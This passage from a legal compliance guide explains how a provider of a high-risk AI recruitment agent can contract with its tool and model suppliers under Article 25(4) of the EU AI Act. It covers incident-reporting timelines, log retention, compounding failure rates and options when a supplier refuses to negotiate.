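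The clauses date from October 2024, so users will have to update them for the 2026 amendments to Article 25, the new fines and the later start date. They also predate MCP, so the drafters could not have considered its changing lists of tools.

| | Commission's procurement clauses | SCL's clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | October 2024 |
| Parties | Public buyer and seller of a high-risk AI system | For clause 40, a provider and its third-party suppliers |
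| Best use in the pipeline | Contract for the ranking subagent, after adaptation | General framework for agreements with all suppliers |
| Main additions for an agent | Live versions, matched logs, disclosure of further subagents | The same, in a schedule for each product, plus the 2026 amendments |
| Poor fit | Tools with no AI in them | Anything that needs detailed technical commitments without a schedule |

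A provider could use SCL's clauses for the framework and borrow from the procurement clauses for the ranking subagent's schedule. It would have to check that the definitions match, because if the two documents use "provider" or "supplier" for different companies, the combined contract could easily assign a duty to the wrong company.

### The Data Act as a precedent

The Commission has recently written contract terms under another digital law, the Data Act, which covers access to data from connected products and switching between cloud services. *EU Data Act* (December 2025), an article by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, reports that the Commission had published a draft Recommendation containing non-binding model terms for sharing data and non-binding standard clauses for cloud contracts.

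The AI Office could follow the same approach. A Recommendation suits voluntary terms because it has official status without binding anyone. The Commission also has separate texts for data sharing and cloud services, so it does not insist on a single template for every relationship. For Article 25(4), the AI Office might write common terms on confidentiality, contacts and disputes, with separate modules for hosted tools, subagents, models and data.

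The precedent is less encouraging about timing. Article 41 of the Data Act required the Commission to recommend its terms before 12 September 2025, when most of that law began to apply, but by December there was still only a draft. The AI Office has no obligation to recommend terms and no deadline, so providers would be unwise to count on having them in time.

The Data Act's cloud clauses may also help the recruitment company move its agent and logs elsewhere if its cloud host refuses to cooperate. They do not replace an Article 25(4) agreement, because the company could switch hosts and still not know why last month's model update changed the scores.

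### When the supplier offers only its own standard terms

A company that sells a search service to thousands of customers will offer a standard contract that they accept online, rather than negotiate with each of them. Such a contract can probably be a "written agreement" under Article 25(4), since the Act does not require individual negotiation or a signature on paper. Whether it satisfies the duty depends on its terms.

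Schnurr reports that providers are already asking their suppliers for clarity about high-risk obligations. A provider can begin by checking the published terms on six subjects. The table uses invented wording to show how a clause that looks adequate can leave a gap.

| Subject | Clause that leaves a gap | Clause that would do more |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk use | "The customer is responsible for complying with all laws" | The customer may use the service in a system for selecting job applicants |
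| Documentation | "See our website for current information" | The supplier keeps dated documentation for every version |
| Changes | "We may change the service at any time" | Notice before a change, and access to the old version for a set period |
| Logs | "We may keep usage data" | A fixed storage period, and access to the records of a given run |
| Audit | "We hold industry certificates" | A test account, or an independent report on agreed questions |
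| Incidents | "We will report personal data breaches" | Prompt notice of faults that may have affected results |

The clause on changes is the most important of these for an agent. If a supplier can change both the service and the contract by posting new terms, it can withdraw its promises the same way. For example, a notice period that the provider agreed to in writing may no longer exist. The provider should at least save a dated copy of the terms it accepted and ask the supplier not to weaken its compliance commitments without the provider's consent.

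Some clauses could prevent the provider from complying. A ban on automated testing might stop the recruitment company from sending pairs of CVs through a subagent to look for bias. A strict confidentiality clause might stop it from including the supplier's test results in its technical documentation or showing them to an authority. It is less of a problem if the contract doesn't mention high-risk use than if it expressly bans it, but the provider still does not know whether the supplier has accepted that use. The provider would do well to settle this before adding the tool to the agent, whatever effect a ban has on the supplier's own duty.

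#### A standard addendum

Instead of rewriting its terms, a supplier could publish an addendum for customers that build high-risk systems. Similarly, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a contract between a company and anyone who processes personal data for it, so many online services already offer a standard data processing agreement that customers can accept without negotiation. Such an agreement helps with security and personal data, but it doesn't need to cover accuracy, tool descriptions or changes to a model.

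An addendum would suit the calendar company well because the same text could serve all its customers. The company would also learn which customers run high-risk systems, something it may not know now. For the ranking firm, a standard addendum could cover the general duties, but the error rates and test access would still need a separate schedule.

The addendum has to take priority over the ordinary terms. Many contracts include a clause that ranks the documents, and if the online terms come first, a general right to change the service could override the promised notice. Limits on liability can also weaken the addendum. A promise to help within two days gives the recruitment company little protection if it can recover at most one month's subscription fee for a breach, so a right to urgent assistance or to leave the contract early may be more useful than damages.

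If a supplier refuses to add anything to its published terms, the provider has to compare those terms with its own list of what is necessary. The published terms may be close enough for a minor tool. For example, a provider using a search service that only confirms certificates might need just stable documentation, a contact for faults and notice of changes. For a subagent that ranks people, standard terms without test results or access to logs would almost certainly be inadequate, and the provider should look for another supplier.

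## How would a provider contract with the suppliers of one recruitment agent?

Suppose the recruitment company plans to launch its agent in January 2028, a month after Article 25(4) starts to apply to recruitment systems. In a typical round, an employer uploads 200 applications and the agent proposes eight people for interview. The failure rates, working times and launch date in this example are illustrative, but the reporting deadlines and the six-month minimum for keeping logs come from the Act.

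The company should collect information from its suppliers while it is still building the agent. Data Protection Report notes that providers are expected under the Act to work on compliance throughout development, and that compiling the technical documentation afterwards is harder.

### What to agree with each supplier

Under the coverage test, the company needs agreements with three of its five suppliers and probably with a fourth, the web-search company. The parser's developers are exempt because they publish it as open-source software.

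| Supplier | Agreement needed? | Terms that matter most | What the company must establish itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host (general-purpose model) | Yes | A fixed model version, notice before the host withdraws it, help from the model's developer | Whether the model's summaries change with an applicant's name or sex |
| Ranking firm | Yes | Error rates by group, access to the old version after an update, records of each run | Whether the whole agent discriminates |
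| Calendar company | Yes | A fixed list of tools, notice of changes, distinct error messages | Whether a failed call can cost someone an interview |
| Web-search company | Probably | Permission for use in recruitment, failure rates, notice of changes | How much search results alter the shortlist |
| Parser's developers | No | None | Which CV layouts the parser misreads |

The company can measure how much web search affects the shortlist by running the same two hundred applications with and without it. If only six of the eight names appear on both shortlists, web search has changed who gets two of the interviews. The company would then have good reason to ask more of its search supplier than of its calendar supplier.

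Testing for discrimination can require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. According to recital 9 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 amendments extend this permission to providers of other AI systems and models, so the ranking firm and the model's developer could run some of these tests too. If the calendar company's server contains no AI, the company could not rely on this permission, so the recruitment company should not ask it for results by ethnic group.

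### How many agreements?

The cloud host has one relevant supplier, the model's developer. Suppose the ranking firm has three: another model developer, a hosting company and a data broker. If the recruitment company signed with every firm except the parser's developers, it would need eight agreements, four with direct suppliers and four with upstream ones. If each firm signed only with its own direct suppliers, the company would need only the first four.

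The ranking firm needs agreements with its own three suppliers in either case, because its subagent is a high-risk system in its own right.

| Who signs | Separate agreements | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment company | 8 | 4 |
| Ranking firm, with its own suppliers | 3 | 3 |
| Cloud host, with the model's developer | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 8 |

The difference is manageable for one agent, but it grows if the ranking firm sells its subagent to 40 companies that build similar agents. With separate agreements, the firm's three suppliers would each have to sign with all 40 companies, for a total of 120 agreements. In a chain, the three agreements the ranking firm already needs could cover every customer, provided they allow the firm to pass the information on.

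If the recruitment company used a chain but also sought a direct agreement with the developer of its general-purpose model, it would sign five.

### How small failure rates add up

The agent makes several calls for each applicant, and one failure can spoil the result. A 1% failure rate that a supplier describes as excellent may therefore be excellent only for a single call. The table gives illustrative figures for an applicant who reaches the interview stage.

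| Component | Calls per applicant | Failure rate per call |
|---|---|---|
| Document parser | 1 | 1% |
| Ranking subagent | 1 | 2% |
| Web search | 3 | 1% |
| General-purpose model | 4 | 0.5% |
| Calendar server | 2 | 1% |

To find the chance that all 11 calls succeed, the company multiplies their success rates:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99³ × 0.995⁴ × 0.99² ≈ 0.904

The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 9.6% for each applicant, even though no component fails more than once in fifty calls. In a recruitment round with eight interviewees, the chance that at least one of them is affected is 1 − 0.904⁸, or about 55%.

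The result also depends on how each supplier measured its rate. Suppose the search company tested its service with English queries, but it fails 5% of the time on queries about foreign certificates. For an applicant with foreign qualifications, the chance of at least one failure rises from 9.6% to about 20%. An average rate would not show this difference, which could amount to discrimination if applicants from some ethnic groups were more likely to have qualified abroad. The provider needs to know which languages, types of query and levels of traffic the supplier tested.

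It also needs separate figures for failures that produce an error message and failures that look like normal answers. If the calendar server returns an error, the orchestrator can try again. With a 1% failure rate and unrelated failures, the first attempt and the retry would both fail about once in 10,000 times. If the search service returns a page about the wrong person, there is no error to trigger a retry.

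The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue. An outage at the cloud host could stop hundreds of calls at once, and a scanned CV that confuses the parser may also produce a bad score. The company should test complete runs and compare the failure rate with the predicted 9.6%. A much higher figure would suggest that a supplier's rate does not hold for recruitment, or that the components interact badly.

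A provider takes a risk if it copies a supplier's rate into the agent's technical documentation without checking it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on reporting serious incidents, counts a system as malfunctioning if it does not achieve the performance stated in that documentation. A malfunction that led to unlawful discrimination could become a serious incident.

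### Working back from a discrimination report

Suppose an employer notices in March 2028 that the agent has rejected almost every woman who applied for engineering jobs. An example of a reportable infringement, according to the European Commission, is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of gender or ethnicity. The Commission would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale, so the provider would probably not have to report one wrongly rejected applicant.

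These rules are not final. The Commission planned to finish its guidance on serious incidents in 2026, but it appears not to have published a final version by early December.

#### The 15-day deadline

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the recruitment company must report a serious incident of this kind within 15 days. The period can start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The company should therefore plan as if the 15 days start when the employer notices the problem, even if the employer hasn't told anyone.

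Under the Commission's draft, the employer should inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider then needs one day to find the affected runs, three to repeat its tests and two to write and approve the report, eight of the 15 days remain for its suppliers. The provider should allow for two rounds of questions, because the first answers will often raise new questions, so each supplier has four days per round.

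| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The employer becomes aware of the incident |
| 1 | The employer informs the recruitment company |
| 2 | The company sends its first questions to suppliers |
| 6 | Suppliers answer, and the company sends further questions |
| 10 | Suppliers answer again |
| 13 | The company finishes its tests |
| 15 | The company submits its report at the latest |

The cloud host, the ranking firm, the calendar company and the search company should each agree to answer urgent questions within four days. The ranking firm would need its own suppliers to agree to answer within about two days, so that it has time to understand their answers and pass them on. The host would need the same from the model's developer. Nobody has promised answers about the parser, so the company's engineers would have to investigate it themselves within the four days. The contracts should count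 calendar days, since four working days can take six days if they include a weekend.

The company cannot always use the full 15 days. Article 73 requires it to report immediately once it has established that the agent caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. If the ranking firm confirms on day 6 that an update lowered women's scores, the company should report then. It may submit an incomplete report and complete it later, so waiting for a supplier's information does not justify reporting late.

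A supplier may also discover the fault first. The Act's deadline for the recruitment company does not depend on when the calendar company or search company learned of the fault, so a supplier could keep quiet for weeks before the deadline starts to run. The agreements should require suppliers to give notice within 24 hours of finding a fault that may have affected applicants. The ranking firm may have to report the incident to the authorities itself, as the provider of its own high-risk system.

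#### When two days may be the limit

The deadline falls to two days if the serious incident is also a "widespread infringement". An unlawful practice can qualify if it harms people's collective interests in several member states, for instance if the same operator commits the same infringement in at least three of them at once. A hosted agent that rejects women in Germany, France and Spain could arguably meet that test. But the European Commission gives environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions as examples of collective interests, and does not mention discrimination in hiring.

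The company should plan to report an incident within 15 days but have a procedure for reporting within two. If the employer uses its full 24 hours, only 24 of those 48 hours remain. The company would need four hours to find the affected runs and eight to prepare the report, which leaves suppliers 12. They could not explain a score in that time, but they could confirm which version was running and that the logs were safe. The company would put those facts in an incomplete first report. This works only if each supplier has an incident contact who answers at night and on weekends.

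The recruitment company needs such a contact too. Under the Commission's draft, the company's reporting duties would pass to the employer if it did not answer the employer within 24 hours. The draft also expects the company to respond to the authorities within 24 hours during an investigation, so suppliers should at least acknowledge urgent questions the same day.

#### What suppliers must leave unchanged

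Under the Commission's draft, software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files can count as alterations that the company must not make before informing the authorities. The calendar company and the ranking firm should therefore both agree to preserve the affected version and its logs on request. If the ranking firm has to switch off a discriminatory version to protect applicants, it can keep a copy for the investigators.

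The suppliers should also describe recent changes that they do not regard as faults. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. In the recruitment agent, a new scoring scale at the ranking firm and an old threshold in the orchestrator could together exclude qualified women, even though each component worked as its maker intended and every supplier could truthfully report that it had found no faults.

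### How long suppliers should keep their logs

Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the recruitment company must keep its logs for a period appropriate to the agent's purpose, and for at least six months. The ranking firm has the same duty for its own high-risk system. The calendar and search companies probably do not, so the recruitment company has to secure their logs by contract.

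A promise to keep logs for 180 days is not quite enough, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. A log from 1 March must be kept until 1 September, which is 184 days. If an employer became aware of discrimination on the last of those days, the company would need the log for up to 15 more days to prepare its report, or up to 199 days in total.

Recruitment may justify keeping logs for longer. Suppose the agent scores an applicant on 1 March, but the employer does not reject her until the round ends on 31 May. If she complains six months after the rejection, the log of her score will be about 275 days old. Adding 15 days for the report, suppliers would need to keep the log for about 290 days, or nine and a half months.

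Article 19 does not specify that the six months start at the end of a recruitment round, so a supplier could reasonably count from the date of each log. The longer period is still sensible because many applicants will not suspect a problem until they are rejected. Once the company reports an incident, the suppliers should keep the relevant logs until the investigation ends, even if this takes longer than 290 days.

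Keeping every CV for that long would create a privacy risk, and the six-month minimum does not apply where EU data protection law provides otherwise. The calendar company could keep the run's reference number, the time, the version and the result of each call, but delete the notes attached to the meeting. The search company would probably need to keep the query and the list of results, since both can change what the agent concludes about an applicant.

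### The search company refuses to negotiate

The recruitment company sends its request, and the search company replies that the same standard terms apply to every customer. The terms neither allow nor forbid use in recruitment. They contain no failure rates, and the search company may change its service without notice. The recruitment company has five choices.

| Choice | Main cost | Remaining risk | Effect under Article 25(4) |
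|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on published documentation and standard terms | Regular testing | The service changes without warning | Arguably enough only if binding terms contain the necessary help |
| Buy through an intermediary that will sign | A higher price and some negotiation | The intermediary cannot explain the search results | Arguably satisfies the duty |
| Confine search to tasks that do not affect the ranking | New code, and checking certificates by hand | Someone later reconnects search to the ranking | Reduces harm, but the duty probably remains |
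| Replace the search service | Negotiation, integration and new tests | The new service has faults of its own | Satisfies the duty if the new supplier signs adequate terms |
| Drop web search | Checking certificates by hand | Recruiters make mistakes | No agreement needed for search |

Relying on **published documentation and standard terms** is the cheapest choice at first. The company could run fixed queries every week, record the results and suspend the tool if the results changed sharply. These tests reduce harm, but the company does them itself, so they do not supply the help that Article 25(4) requires the parties to specify. Terms without failure rates or notice of changes are probably inadequate for a search service that can determine two of eight interviews.

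A cloud host might act as an intermediary, selling access to the same search service and signing an agreement for it. The host could promise to keep logs, give notice when it changed its own software and answer questions within four days. But it could not promise to explain why one page ranked above another unless the search company had agreed to tell it. According to the SCL AI Group's notes, resellers are similarly unlikely to accept more responsibility than the original provider has accepted towards them.

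If Article 25(4) covers only direct suppliers, the agreement with the host should satisfy it as long as the terms are adequate. If it also covers upstream suppliers, the search company would still have to sign an agreement with the provider. Buying through a host is therefore defensible, though the provider would be paying mainly for better logs and a reliable contact.

**Restricting web search.** The company could block web search until the recruiter has chosen the interviewees, then use it only to find directions to the employer's office. A search error could then give a candidate the wrong directions but would not affect who was chosen for an interview. Removing search from the scoring but showing the results to the recruiter would not be enough, because the results could still influence who gets an interview.

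Confining the search service to certain tasks probably does not remove the duty to have an agreement, because the agent would still use the service. It does reduce what the agreement has to contain. If the service only gives directions to an office, the provider needs almost no help from the search company to comply with the Act, so the standard terms may be sufficient.

To replace the service, the company could look for a search company that accepts its terms, or use a service that only checks certificates against an official register. The register service would also be a supplier, but its answers would be easier to test than general search results. Schnurr expects market incentives to lead providers to choose suppliers that can support their compliance. That may happen slowly for web search, because losing a few recruitment customers would matter little to a large search company.

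If the company dropped web search, the employers' recruiters would have to check the eight certificates themselves. At six minutes each, this would take 48 minutes per round. If the company needed 100 hours to find, connect and test a replacement, it would save time overall only after 125 rounds. A busy agent could complete that many within months, but the recruiters would do the checking in the meantime, so the company might have to lower its price.

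For this agent, the safest course is to launch without web search and look for a replacement if customers ask for one. The company loses little, because the agent needs search for only eight people per round. If the company cannot do without the service, the next best choice is to buy it through an intermediary and keep the search company's refusal on file.

### Signs that an agreement exists only on paper

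A signed document may still give the company very little. Several weaknesses are visible in the text:

- It names "the service" but no version or specification. The SCL AI Group suggests defining the product by reference to a specification, or to its technical documentation where that exists.
- It gives a general sales or support address, with no contact for incidents.
- It lets the supplier change the product without notice, or counts a new post on the supplier's website as notice.
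- It states an error rate without describing the test behind it.
- It contains the same schedule for the calendar server as for the ranking subagent, although only one of them scores people.
- It promises "reasonable assistance" but sets no deadline for an answer.

Other signs appear only once the agent is running. If the orchestrator has recorded five changes to the calendar server's tool descriptions and the calendar company announced none of them, the notice clause is not working. The ranking firm's notice clause is not working either if its scores shift every few months but its documentation still has the date of the original contract.

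The company can test its supplier agreements with a short exercise before launch and once a year afterwards. On a Friday evening, it asks each supplier which version was in use during a real or test run five months earlier, what the component returned, and whether the logs still exist. A supplier with a working agreement should acknowledge the question the same day and answer it by Tuesday. If the message bounces or the logs are gone, the company can fix the problem before it has a real incident to report.
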